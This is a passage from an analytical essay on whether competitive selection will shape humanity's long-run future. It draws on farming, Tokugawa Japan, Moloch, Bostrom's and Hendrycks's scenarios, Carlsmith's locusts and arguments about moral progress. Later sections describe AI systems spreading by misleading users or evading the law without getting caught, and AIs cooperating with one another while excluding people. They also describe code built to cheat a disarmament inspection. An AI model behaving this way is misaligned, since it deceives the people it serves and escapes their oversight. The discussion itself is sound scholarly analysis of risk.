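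This is plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to test. Dafoe admits that an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness could explain the behaviour equally well. One test is whether states exposed to attack modernise sooner than sheltered ones, as they should if they modernise because they fear defeat.

### How fast an advantage spreads

A little arithmetic shows how strong the pressure has to be. Let x be the share of people who follow some practice, and suppose that their numbers grow faster than everyone else's by s per year. The odds, x/(1 − x), are the ratio of adopters to everyone else. The logarithm of the odds then rises by s each year:

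ln[x/(1 − x)] after t years = ln[x/(1 − x)] at the start + st.

At a share of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 and their natural logarithm is about −4.6. At 50%, the logarithm is zero, so getting from 1% to 50% takes about 4.6/s years.

| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 4,600 |
| 0.5% | about 920 |
| 2% | about 230 |
| 10% | about 46 |

Going from 50% to 99% takes just as long. These figures are rough, because real advantages change as a practice spreads (the first army with muskets gains more than the last).

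Suppose a tax, ban or boycott reduces the adopters' annual advantage from s to s − p. If s is 2%, a penalty p of 1.5% lengthens the spread from 230 years to 920, a penalty of 2% stops it, and a larger one reverses it. Governance would therefore have to reduce or remove the advantage. Nobody needs to persuade the adopters that the practice is bad if it no longer benefits them, but the penalty has to reach all of them and last as long as the advantage does. If only half the world's countries impose it, the practice spreads at full speed in the other half, and those countries grow relative to the rest.

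### Farming

Assadi treats farming as the prime example of a change that nobody chose. His account depends on two claims that archaeologists can check: early farmers lived worse than foragers, and farming spread because farmers multiplied rather than because foragers saw it and liked it.

Skeletons provide evidence for the first claim, because hungry or sick children grow less. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined the skeletons of 407 adults from foraging and farming populations in Central and Southeast Europe. It found that growth suffered after the move to farming and recovered gradually over 6,000 years, or more than two hundred generations. Researchers first reported in the 1980s that people in many places became shorter when they took up farming. Later studies have largely confirmed this, according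 to the 2021 review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*. The likely causes are a greater risk of famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in permanent settlements.

Farmers may have worked harder too. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*, a 2024 review, notes that children in farming societies generally start work earlier than the children of foragers. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who both farm and forage, people who spend more time farming have less time to sit and rest.

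But the decline in health was uneven. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a 2023 study of the central Mediterranean, accepts the general picture of a population boom and worse health. It also cites a growing body of research showing that foragers and farmers in many regions differed less than expected in size, diet and disease. A few populations grew slightly taller for a while. So farming usually made people less healthy, but the health of some early farmers may have declined very little.

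Evidence from Europe strongly supports the second claim. The later population would have no forager ancestry if farmers had moved in, had children only with one another and taught nobody, but that ancestry would have survived if foragers had learned to farm. Earlier researchers considered only the speed at which farming spread, and attributed between none and about 40% of that speed to foragers learning to farm. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (2025) also considers ancestry, and concludes that such learning was limited.

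Farmers spread from northwest Anatolia through the Balkans into central Europe, and *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (2025) finds that they had more children with local foragers as the generations passed. Some foragers, or at least their children, must have ended up in farming communities, though DNA can't show whether they joined willingly.

Assadi acknowledges this gap in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. He points out that no one left a memoir about becoming a farmer against their will, and he calls the story a plausible account of the big picture. He also judges a change by what people would have chosen beforehand, since those who grow up in the changed world may come to like it.

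The advantage need not have been large. If farming took 4,000 years to spread from 1% to 99% of a region's people, the advantage s was only about 0.23% a year, or roughly six extra people per hundred in each 25-year generation. A family could hardly have noticed a difference that small, let alone organised against it.

### Japan and the gun

Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately resisted competitive pressure, and found one in Tokugawa Japan. The regime restored a feudal order with the samurai at the top, restricted guns and wanted little contact with the outside world. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, added that only an island could have done this for so long. On the steppes of Asia, fear of invasion would have kept rulers focused on defence. Because the sea protected it, Japan could fall far behind before anyone was able to take advantage.

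Commodore Matthew Perry ended this isolation in 1853, when he arrived with American steamships that gave off black smoke and could move against the wind without sails. He made clear what his cannon could do to the shore and said he would return in a year to complete the negotiations. By Dafoe's account, the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, and he replied that he would bring more. About fifteen years of upheaval followed before a new government took power in the emperor's name and sent people abroad to collect books on every industrial art. Less than a century after Perry's visit, Japan was fighting Britain and the United States for control of Asia.

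Dafoe goes too far when he says that Japan "uninvented" firearms and forgot how to make them. Guns remained common in the countryside, where villagers kept matchlocks under official licence to drive deer and wild boar off their crops. Samurai still studied gunnery in specialist schools. The government controlled who could make and own guns but never abolished them, and armies stopped using them in major battles mainly because the civil wars had ended. Japan did largely stop improving its guns, and its standard gun in 1850 was still a matchlock much like those of 1600.

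This makes Japan a weaker example of a country giving up a weapon, but a better example of Dafoe's thesis. The Tokugawa had defeated their rivals at home and the sea kept foreign ones away, so for two centuries nobody had to build a better gun. Saga, a domain that helped guard the port of Nagasaki and was one of the most exposed parts of the country, began casting Western-style iron cannon shortly before Perry came. That is slight evidence of vicarious selection, since we would expect an exposed domain to move early if fear of defeat was the motive.

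This is still only one case, and Dafoe chose it because it is unusually clear. In most other cases, he says, communities also imitate those they admire, who are often rich and powerful, so it is hard to tell whether they were forced to change.

### The general statement

The blogger Scott Alexander extended the idea well beyond war and trade in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, named after the monstrous god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander asks what keeps a feature of the world going if everyone hates it. He answers that people competing for something sometimes get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the others lose out. Once everyone has taken it, their relative positions are the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed.

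One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats with more food than they can eat. They laze about and make art until there are as many rats as the island can feed. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art, though none ever decided that art was worthless. Any sect that revives it soon dies out.

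Competition can also give people what they want. A coffee plantation struggling to survive still has to keep its coffee good enough that customers buy it and its wages high enough that workers stay. Alexander thinks this largely explains why capitalist democracies have done so well. But a single invention can remove these limits. If someone invents a pesticide that raises the yield but makes customers ill without their knowing why, plantations that use it will outcompete those that don't. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer needs to please the workers.

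Alexander lists four things that hold the process back:

- spare resources, which let people survive while doing things that don't help them compete
- physical limits, such as a worker's need for sleep
- the need to satisfy customers, workers and voters
- coordination, through governments, social codes and other ways of making and enforcing agreements

He expects better technology to weaken the first three, which would leave coordination to do most of the work.

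The essay groups rather different problems under one name. In another of its examples, every citizen of an imaginary country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it. No one gains from the shocks, so an agreement to stop would hold without enforcement, as it would among hockey players who go without helmets only for fear of ridicule. The rats, however, are in the position Dafoe describes. Their agreement would need lasting enforcement, because any sect that broke it would multiply.

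Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and suggests that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. Good intentions alone don't answer the argument about selection, since a generous plantation owner can still go bankrupt. But a little unselfishness matters if people use it to punish those who take the advantage. If the advantage is worth 2% a year, slightly unselfish customers and neighbours can cancel it by imposing a 2% penalty.

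### Whether selection is still strong

Wiblin objected to applying this to the present. Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, he argued, so it surely doesn't design its cities or choose its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined a great deal, but he thinks it still matters because a warning that the country is losing ground to an adversary can push governments into reform. He also pointed to the Second World War, which helped end Britain's local electricity systems. That example is about eighty years old, though, and politicians can warn of foreign rivals whether or not the danger is real.

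The economist Robin Hanson goes further than Wiblin in *Our Big Oops*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Three hundred years ago, Hanson writes, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease struck them often, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that had changed for the worse. Now a single elite culture dominates a few hundred national ones, and "cultures hardly ever die anymore". Firms and their methods still face stiff competition, but norms that are hard for individuals to change, such as how many children people have, face very little. He thinks cultures without selection drift into habits that damage them.

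Hanson thinks the main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others. The Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling in number about every twenty years, which gives an s of about 3.5% if everyone else's numbers stay level. At that rate, a group that began as one person in ten thousand would make up half the population after about 270 years, which agrees with Hanson's estimate of a few centuries. This growth is fast by the standards of farming but very slow compared with modern technology, and it continues only if the children stay in the group and keep having large families.

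Imitation among nations is another reason to doubt that competition explains much of modern life. Hanson observes in *The World Forager Elite*, another Overcoming Bias post, that when one country forgoes a useful technology, others usually copy its caution. If nations really competed, the others should be keener to try it. Much of the world followed the United States in regulating aeroplanes heavily. Some people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, and it didn't. Hanson's explanation is that elites around the world talk to one another and reach a common view, and that a regulator who departs from it will take far more of the blame if something goes wrong.

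Examples can't show how common this is, and some of them have other explanations. As Hanson notes, nuclear power is close enough to nuclear weapons for the great powers to have pressured other countries about it. Some of the rules may also be sensible, in which case governments would agree on them without copying each other. Imitation doesn't always weaken selection either, since a country that copies a richer neighbour's factories speeds up the spread of whatever made the neighbour rich. The objection is strongest where countries copy a practice that makes them poorer or weaker, because competition alone would make such a practice less common.

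Assadi's example of a harmful practice that persists is that many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear energy is generally safer. This causes more illness and lost work. He adds that religions and political constitutions can last for centuries without being the most competitive arrangement available.

This is weaker evidence against selection than it looks. If a restriction lowered a country's annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, then by the arithmetic above, countries that kept it would take about 4,600 years to fall from 99% of the total to half. We would therefore expect the restriction to survive its first fifty years whether or not selection was working. But a force that takes thousands of years to remove a bad energy policy has little bearing on what people can choose this century, and the technology will change long before that process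 is complete.

### The reply that the present is an exception

Assadi accepts that the modern world probably involves more choice and imitation than selection, but he argues that this may not last because it depends on wealth and rapid technological change. People today are far richer than subsistence requires, so they can afford unprofitable practices. Technology also changes so quickly that no set of institutions has time to win before the conditions that favoured it disappear. If technology ever stopped changing, competition would have enough time to select the institutions best suited to that technology.

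Hanson's 2009 Overcoming Bias post *This is the Dream Time* makes the argument about wealth. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth at anything like the present rate must therefore end. If population keeps growing after that, income per person will fall until most people live near subsistence. Hanson calls our period the dream time because people are rich enough to live long, comfortable lives even with wildly mistaken beliefs.

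Assadi illustrates the contrast with a fisherman living at subsistence, who could starve if he is wrong about where the fish are. Even strange-looking beliefs may have been useful to people under such pressure. He describes a people in Canada who used bones to divine where to hunt caribou. This made their choice of hunting ground random, so the caribou couldn't learn which places to avoid. One case doesn't show that most such beliefs were useful, and Assadi says a balanced judgement would need a list of all of them.

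The first half of Hanson's argument, that rapid growth can't continue for a million years, is very hard to dispute. The second half, that income per person will fall to subsistence, is much less secure. It requires population to catch up, and people in rich countries have responded to wealth by having fewer children. Hanson replies that groups with large families will eventually outnumber the rest unless strong central controls prevent it. Assadi has doubts about this and recommends a research note by Kevin Kuruc and colleagues, who argue that children inheriting their parents' taste for large families isn't enough to guarantee long-term growth. Assadi thinks digital minds could bring subsistence back more easily, since anyone could copy them, but he calls this speculative.

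Hanson's later post, *Our Big Oops*, also complicates the earlier one. In it, the fertile religious groups take over the world and become rich, healthy and peaceful, and then their cultures begin to drift too. On that account the exception could recur, with periods of hard selection between periods of comfort.

These arguments don't show when competition will prevail. The argument from the number of atoms allows many more centuries of growth, so a person can believe that competition will prevail eventually and still think that people now have unusual freedom. Hanson also thinks we have this freedom. *This is the Dream Time* imagines distant descendants looking back on our period as the time when a few decisions about coordination, perhaps on nuclear weapons or "rampaging robots", permanently changed their options.

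## Whether competition will go on deciding, and whether good values would survive it

Hanson's dream time will end unless something stops competition from shaping how people live. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors drives it in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The outcome must differ, by a large and lasting margin, from what the dominant actors would have picked if they could have settled the matter before the competition began.

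Several similar outcomes fall outside the definition. A compromise within the dominant actors' bargaining range counts as chosen, even if it leaves everyone a little dissatisfied. Competition that someone sets up on purpose, such as an election, doesn't make a future evolutionary. Extinction is also excluded, even if an arms race causes it, because Assadi asks only what happens if humanity survives.

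An evolutionary future could also turn out well. In the bad case, which Dafoe named "value erosion", competition permanently destroys much of what people care about. The result might still be better than nothing, but it would fall far short of what was possible.

Competition could shape the long-run future by selecting the practices that suit a technology that has stopped changing. It could also do so by changing what the actors want. For example, employers might keep copying the digital minds that most enjoy work and deleting the others. If the remaining minds later form a world government, they may freely choose a future of endless work.

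### Three ways out, and a lower bound

Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from deciding. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Independent states could agree to ban them and enforce the agreement, which he calls strong multilateral coordination. Or there could be a strong defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them, so that each community could ignore its rivals. The argument then goes:

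1. If none of these conditions holds, competition will decide.
2. None of them is assured.
3. So anyone who is confident that humanity will choose its future must be confident that at least one of them will hold.

This gives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

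Suppose the chance of a world government is 50%, the chance of strong coordination if there is no world government is 40%, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither is 30%. The chance that none of the three happens is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21%.

The 21% is a minimum because each condition only makes it possible for humanity to choose its future, so the other 79% includes cases where it doesn't. A world government might let competition run, or break up after a million years, which is still a small part of the time the Earth has left. It might also not know which rules lead to the future it wants. But the calculation assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, the minimum falls to about 19%.

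The conclusion can hold without near-certainty about any particular condition. If each condition has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, the bound is only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But it is hard to justify 80% each time, because the failures may have a common cause. If states can't form a world government because they don't trust each other, they will probably struggle to keep treaties too. Defence may work the other way, since a world that nobody has managed to conquer is more likely to be one where defence is strong.

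The first premise is the most doubtful. Competition might lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway, and then the future wouldn't be evolutionary. Technology might also keep changing too fast for any set of practices to win. If q is the probability that the future is evolutionary when all three conditions fail, the bound in the example becomes 0.21q. Assadi's formula sets q at 1, while a q of 0.8 would give a bound of about 17%.

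It is harder to think of a fourth way to stop competition deliberately. Assadi discusses whether people's values will converge as they learn more, but he treats convergence as something that makes coordination easier, not as a separate way to stop competition. That seems right, because even if everyone alive agreed, someone would still have to stop a few later dissenters from multiplying.

### World government and the danger of tyranny

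No state has ever ruled the whole world, although the largest states have become much larger. Advanced AI could change this by making one country's economy grow far faster than the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%, and he puts the United States and China at roughly 15% each.

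That figure is too high for a similar acceleration. Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same multiple would take a country from 15% of world output to about 75%, and reaching 95% would require a multiple of more than 100. Wealth also doesn't translate directly into conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it much more influence than the size of its economy would suggest. A reliable way to block nuclear missiles might matter more than any amount of growth.

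AI could also make a very large state easier to run. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, asks why ancient Egypt didn't keep growing until it ruled everything, when each conquest paid for more troops. One reason is that a pharaoh had to send a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself instead, and if the copies stayed loyal, which nobody can yet guarantee, this limit on the size of empires would disappear.

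The greatest danger of a world government is permanent tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that a global totalitarian state would have no neighbours to show its subjects or its elite that people can live better. It could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because forbidding all change is simpler than working out which changes threaten the regime. If AI systems enforced its laws, its rulers wouldn't have to worry about disloyal police or a weak successor.

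A looser arrangement doesn't remove this danger. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces, so sufficiently strong coordination between states would also count. Bostrom thinks a singleton could leave most of life alone, but warns that creating one may raise the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime.

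### Coordination without a world government

People sometimes manage a shared resource without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and each moved along by one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

States have a harder time, for two main reasons. They often don't know each other's strength, and a state that proves its own can give away secrets. The United States, for example, might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without revealing how to destroy them. States also can't reliably commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The favoured country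 is now stronger and can demand more.

Technology might help with both problems. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Countries might also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement whatever their governments later want. AI systems that could read each other's code might make promises that people can't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that some developments during a period of very rapid AI progress will help solve coordination problems, while others will make them worse.

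The danger is that one party secretly subverts the machinery everyone else trusts. Assadi's example is the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks harmless but isn't. In 2015, entrants had to cheat a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program passed its tests and then accepted objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a country could have kept its weapons and received credit for dismantling them. Formal methods of checking code might have caught the trick, though the parties could still misunderstand what they had agreed to check. Modern neural networks are harder to check, because you can learn little about what they will do by reading their code.

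Even honest coordination can go wrong. States that can force outsiders to obey a treaty have much of the power of a world government. And if AI systems become very good at making agreements with one another, people may be left out of those agreements.

### Defence without agreement

Before ships could cross the open ocean, distance protected foragers on the Andaman Islands from the farmers who were displacing foragers on the mainland, without any treaty or government. Assadi suggests that distance could also protect communities in space. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can affect another.

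A group could then compete hard now and pursue its real values once it was safe. This takes patience, and the group's values have to survive the competition. Nobody knows whether AI will make defence on Earth easier or harder.

If a territory's defences are too strong for anyone to seize it, outsiders can't stop its ruler from torturing the people inside. Such defences also stop competition only between territories, not within them. Ruthless firms may still outcompete decent ones inside a secure country unless its government prevents this.

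Given these dangers, it matters whether trying to stop value erosion would do much good. Assadi measures this as

tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given an effort to stop it).

He suspects the difference is small. People who fear value erosion tend to think decisions have little effect on history, which should make them doubt their own plans too. That doubt is reasonable, but it would be weaker if a new technology briefly made one of the three conditions easier to bring about.

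### Why competition might remove what people value

Bostrom's first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, begins with people who copy their minds onto computers. To save effort, they start buying separate services to do their arithmetic, their talking, and eventually their decision-making. Those who insist on doing these things themselves become less competitive. The result may be a rich and very complex economy with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom considers this a catastrophe because no one is left to enjoy the wealth, not because machines have replaced biological people.

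In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but do dull work without a break. Humour, friendship, art and sport helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help in a different economy.

Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive just because they are useful for showing off. Displays that are hard to fake, like the peacock's tail, can last because they show others that their owner is healthy, clever or rich. But digital minds may not need to attract mates, and an auditor could check their abilities more easily than they could demonstrate them by writing a poem. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as the competitive destruction of property by Kwakiutl chiefs. These replies and the scenarios are speculative, and Bostrom claims only that we have no good reason to rule them out.

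Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the stronger claim that AI is subject to natural selection, which he expects to favor selfish systems. By selfish he means that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Natural selection can occur outside biology, wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers make many different ones, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its own AI not to get caught, the rival's AI has more options and will sometimes earn more.

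This could happen fast. A variant with a 10% advantage per generation needs about 46 generations to go from 1% of the population to half, by the arithmetic used for farming. That takes more than a thousand years for people, but less than a year for AI systems that developers replace every week.

The obvious objection is that developers are selecting AI for usefulness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes the urge to dominate to past competition for food and other resources, and finds nothing comparable in AI training. Developers train AI to satisfy users, which is close to the opposite of selfishness.

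This is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent machine will want power, but a weaker answer to Hendrycks, whose argument is about which systems people copy. Users reward an AI for seeming useful, and they can't always tell when it misleads them or harms someone else. Such an AI can spread the way the pesticide does in Alexander's coffee example, where customers don't know what is making them ill. Better testing would help, but someone has to pay for it. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the human effort that keeps AI aligned can die out when everyone shares the benefits equally, because those who leave the effort to others do better.

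Hendrycks's argument depends less on defensive advantage than Bostrom's does, because firms adopt an AI to make money, which requires no invasion. A country with a strong defence could refuse such systems without fear of conquest, but it would still have to enforce the refusal at home.

Defence matters a great deal to Bostrom, who argues that a country protecting less productive ways of living would lose out to rivals that didn't, so control has to be global. He distinguishes two ways of losing. Competitors might take everything people have, or people might keep what they have while their share of a growing total shrinks towards nothing. A strong defence could prevent only the first. Bostrom thinks the second would still be a disaster, because the winners would use up stars and planets that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist may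 find that outcome much easier to accept.

### Whether good agents can copy what works

People's values may remain competitive even if people themselves do not. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares this to hiring a guard to protect your children. The guard does the work, but does it in service of your values. AI might likewise do nearly all the work in the future and still do it for human purposes. This leaves open whether agents with good purposes would lose to agents with other ones.

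The strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that good values wouldn't lose out in competition. An agent that wants to make people happy and one that wants to make paperclips both need resources first. Whatever the paperclip maker does to get them, the other agent can do too, and the two differ only in what they finally use the resources for. Neither has a growth advantage, so if they start with equal resources, they should end up with about equal resources.

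This is a good answer to Bostrom's hobbyists, at least in the short run. They could stop knitting, compete as hard as everyone else, and resume once they were safe. But if rivals can always attack, the hobbyists can never safely stop competing, and the temporary strategy becomes permanent. The reply therefore works only if defenders have an advantage or peace can be enforced, and if the hobbyists still like knitting by the time they are safe.

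Carlsmith's main objection is that some values give an advantage that others can't copy. He imagines "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to travel to the next one 1% faster. Even an agent that only wanted to make paperclips wouldn't do this, since it would want the galaxy for paperclips.

Alexander's essay on Moloch also blurs a distinction that Carlsmith thinks is important, between competitors who would all prefer to stop and locusts, which would not. In an ordinary arms race, an agreement to stop would help every side. But no bargain can give locusts something they like better than consuming everything, so others would have to prevent them from arising or keep them weak. Those others would still benefit from forming an alliance against the locusts.

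There are also less exotic failures. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a strategy of lying and keep its values. An agent that cares about fragile human bodies has to protect them, and its rivals don't. Reckless agents may move first while careful ones are still thinking, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid growth could favour the least conscientious. These cases are more worrying than locusts because people like these rivals already exist. Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to search all possible values for one that beats yours, since agents with those values may never exist.

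Some people Carlsmith has talked to are confident that defence will win in space. A commenter on the published talk puts the chance at perhaps 80%, and concludes that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by only about 20%. That conclusion requires more than a strong defence. If locusts set out at the same time as everyone else and travel 1% faster, they will reach every distant galaxy first, and a strong defence would then protect their claims. The conclusion also requires everyone to travel at nearly the same top speed, so that burning a galaxy to go faster gains almost nothing.

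A world of locusts might contain some good things. The locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and any mind that can model itself may be conscious. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but wouldn't want the future to depend on it. He concludes that the best futures probably require considerable limits on competition, and that the power to impose those limits is frightening.

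### When competition produces cooperation

Competition has already produced much of what these writers fear losing. Millidge points out that humans evolved under harsh competition, which gave us affection, play and a sense of fairness because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Harsh competition can also sustain variety. Plankton have competed for sunlight for a very long time and are still enormously varied, partly because when one species becomes common, others tend to evolve ways of exploiting it.

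This refutes the idea that competition must destroy everything except the drive to reproduce. But cooperation pays only under certain conditions. Suppose that cheating a partner brings a one-time gain g and costs the cheater future help worth b at each later meeting. If there is always a probability w of another meeting, the expected number of further meetings is w/(1 − w). Honesty then pays when

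b × w/(1 − w) > g.

If w is 0.9, the cheater gives up nine more rounds of help, so honesty is the better choice whenever 9b is greater than g. Millidge expects AI systems to have long lives, good memories and ways of inspecting one another, all of which would favour honesty between them.

But the benefit b may be close to zero when an AI deals with a person. Hendrycks notes that people seldom cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer us, and meeting them more often doesn't change that. Biologists also explain some kindness by kinship. Evolution favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the cost. AI systems are far more closely related to each other than to us. So competition could produce societies of AI systems that are warm and loyal to each other but have no reason to cooperate with people.

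Millidge also thinks cooperation requires roughly equal power, since a dictator doesn't need to care what others think. Power is equal enough if no one is stronger than all the others combined, because the others can then unite against a bully. Hendrycks hopes cooperative AI systems could police selfish ones in this way, in an alliance he calls an AI Leviathan.

The case for cooperation therefore holds only if neither attack nor defence is too strong. If attack is too easy, one agent may conquer the rest before they can unite. If defence is too strong, the alliance can't punish an agent that cheats, except by refusing to deal with it. So the strong defences that would save a peaceful community in Assadi's argument could also protect a criminal in Millidge's.

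People sometimes help those who can offer nothing in return, and over time they have extended their concern to strangers, other races and animals. Hendrycks considers the hope that AI systems will do the same as they become wiser. For this to keep people safe, moral truths would have to exist and be discoverable by reason, they would have to be good for humans, and the AI systems would have to act on them. Hendrycks thinks any of these could be true but that relying on all three would be reckless.

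## The claim that history bends towards justice

Hendrycks would not rely on AI systems growing kinder as they grow wiser, but many people believe something similar about humanity. The image of a moral arc comes from a sermon by Theodore Parker, an American preacher who campaigned against slavery. Parker thought that justice acts on people much as gravity acts on matter, so a person or nation can defy it for a while but not for ever. The historian Nico Slate quotes the passage, published in 1853, in *Hope, Faith, and Metaphor in African American History*, an essay for the African American Intellectual History Society. Parker admitted that the arc was too long for him to work out its shape from experience, but he could "divine it by conscience" and was sure that it bent towards justice.

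Martin Luther King Jr. made the line famous. He may have found it in a magazine article of December 1956 that had cut Parker's passage down to one sentence. When the year-long boycott of segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, ended in victory that month, King (1956), in *Statement on Ending the Bus Boycott*, told the protesters that they had kept going in the faith that God struggled beside them and that the arc "is bending toward justice". Barack Obama later added that it "doesn't bend on its own" and that people have to bend it. Slate notes that all three men wanted to move their listeners to act, but also suggested that success was assured. Parker and King offered a reason to persevere and did not claim to have proved anything about history. More recently, philosophers have looked for evidence.

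### Three claims in one

The slogan runs together three claims:

1. Moral progress has happened.
2. Something that tends to recur caused it.
3. It will continue.

There is plenty of evidence that the world has become more just. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer 2016) collects much of it. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half were by 2011. Slavery, once common, is now illegal everywhere. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA, explains that progress means only that things are better than they were, not that the world is now good. It also separates changes in moral attitudes from improvements such as the fall in child mortality, which may owe more to medicine than to changes in attitudes.

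Progress could have happened without a recurring cause. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that liberal values may have spread in a single wave that depended on who industrialised first and who won the great wars. If the industrial revolution had begun in China, people today might be less individualistic, and authoritarian values might be far more common if Germany had won the Second World War.

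A cause of past progress can also recur without being able to correct every wrong. Many groups won their rights by persuading, protesting and striking. These methods may work again for any group that can use them, but chickens can't. The third claim therefore requires more than the second. Whatever drove past progress has to survive changes in technology and politics, and it has to be able to correct the wrongs that remain.

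### Resistance to injustice

The philosopher Joshua Cohen argued in 1997 that injustice helps to destroy the institutions that practise it. His example was slavery. A review of his collected essays, *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen*, gives the core of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People have basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
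2. Slavery is unjust because it tramples on these interests.
3. People whose interests an institution tramples on tend to resist it, and some others oppose it on moral grounds.
4. This resistance is costly, so the institution is harder to maintain than one that respects people's interests.
5. So the facts that made slavery unjust also helped to end it.

The conclusion is modest. Injustice is part of the explanation for the end of slavery, and Cohen leaves room for economics, war and luck.

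On Cohen's account, the injustice of slavery consists in what it does to people's interests. A sceptic might say that the second premise is unnecessary, because we can explain why enslaved people ran away by citing their misery, without mentioning justice. But on this account, that explanation already cites what makes slavery unjust. Some opponents of slavery were also never enslaved, and it is hard to explain their opposition without mentioning their belief that slavery was wrong.

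The fourth premise is weaker. Resistance raises the cost of an unjust institution, but slaveholders will pay for guards and patrols as long as forced labour brings in more than it costs to control. This is presumably why slavery could last for thousands of years despite resistance. Slaveholders also resist when reformers threaten their property, so Cohen's argument needs an imbalance between the two sides. There is one, because a just society, unlike a slave society, can protect everyone's basic interests, including those of former masters. This imbalance makes justice easier to keep once people have it, but doesn't guarantee that they will achieve it.

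### Convergence on moral truth

Huemer wants to explain a much broader change, the shift towards liberalism. He uses "liberalism" to mean an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Over several centuries, opinion on slavery, torture, war, empire, race and votes for women has moved in this direction in most of the world. Huemer thinks a change this consistent, long and widespread can't be random.

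He then tries to rule out the other explanations. Genetic evolution is much too slow to explain why openly racist laws, which were respectable in parts of the United States until the 1960s, no longer are. He also doubts that each reform had its own separate cause. Abraham Lincoln's need to win a war helps explain why American slaves became free, but it can't explain why every other country abolished slavery too. Even if slavery ended because it suited farming better than industry, it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated causes turned people against torture and in favour of women's votes at around the same time.

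Huemer's own explanation draws on the history of science. An ancient Egyptian story made the Earth the child of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois told of a muskrat that piled mud on a turtle's back. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree about how the Earth formed, because there was a fact to discover and people had some means of discovering it. Moral opinion has also converged slowly after early disagreement. Huemer infers that liberalism is roughly true and that humanity is gradually discovering this. He adds that the cultural and biological biases that can explain why people favour their own tribe can't easily explain why they stop doing so.

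The argument from coincidence works well against the view that each reform had a separate cause, but less well against the view that one social cause changed many attitudes together.

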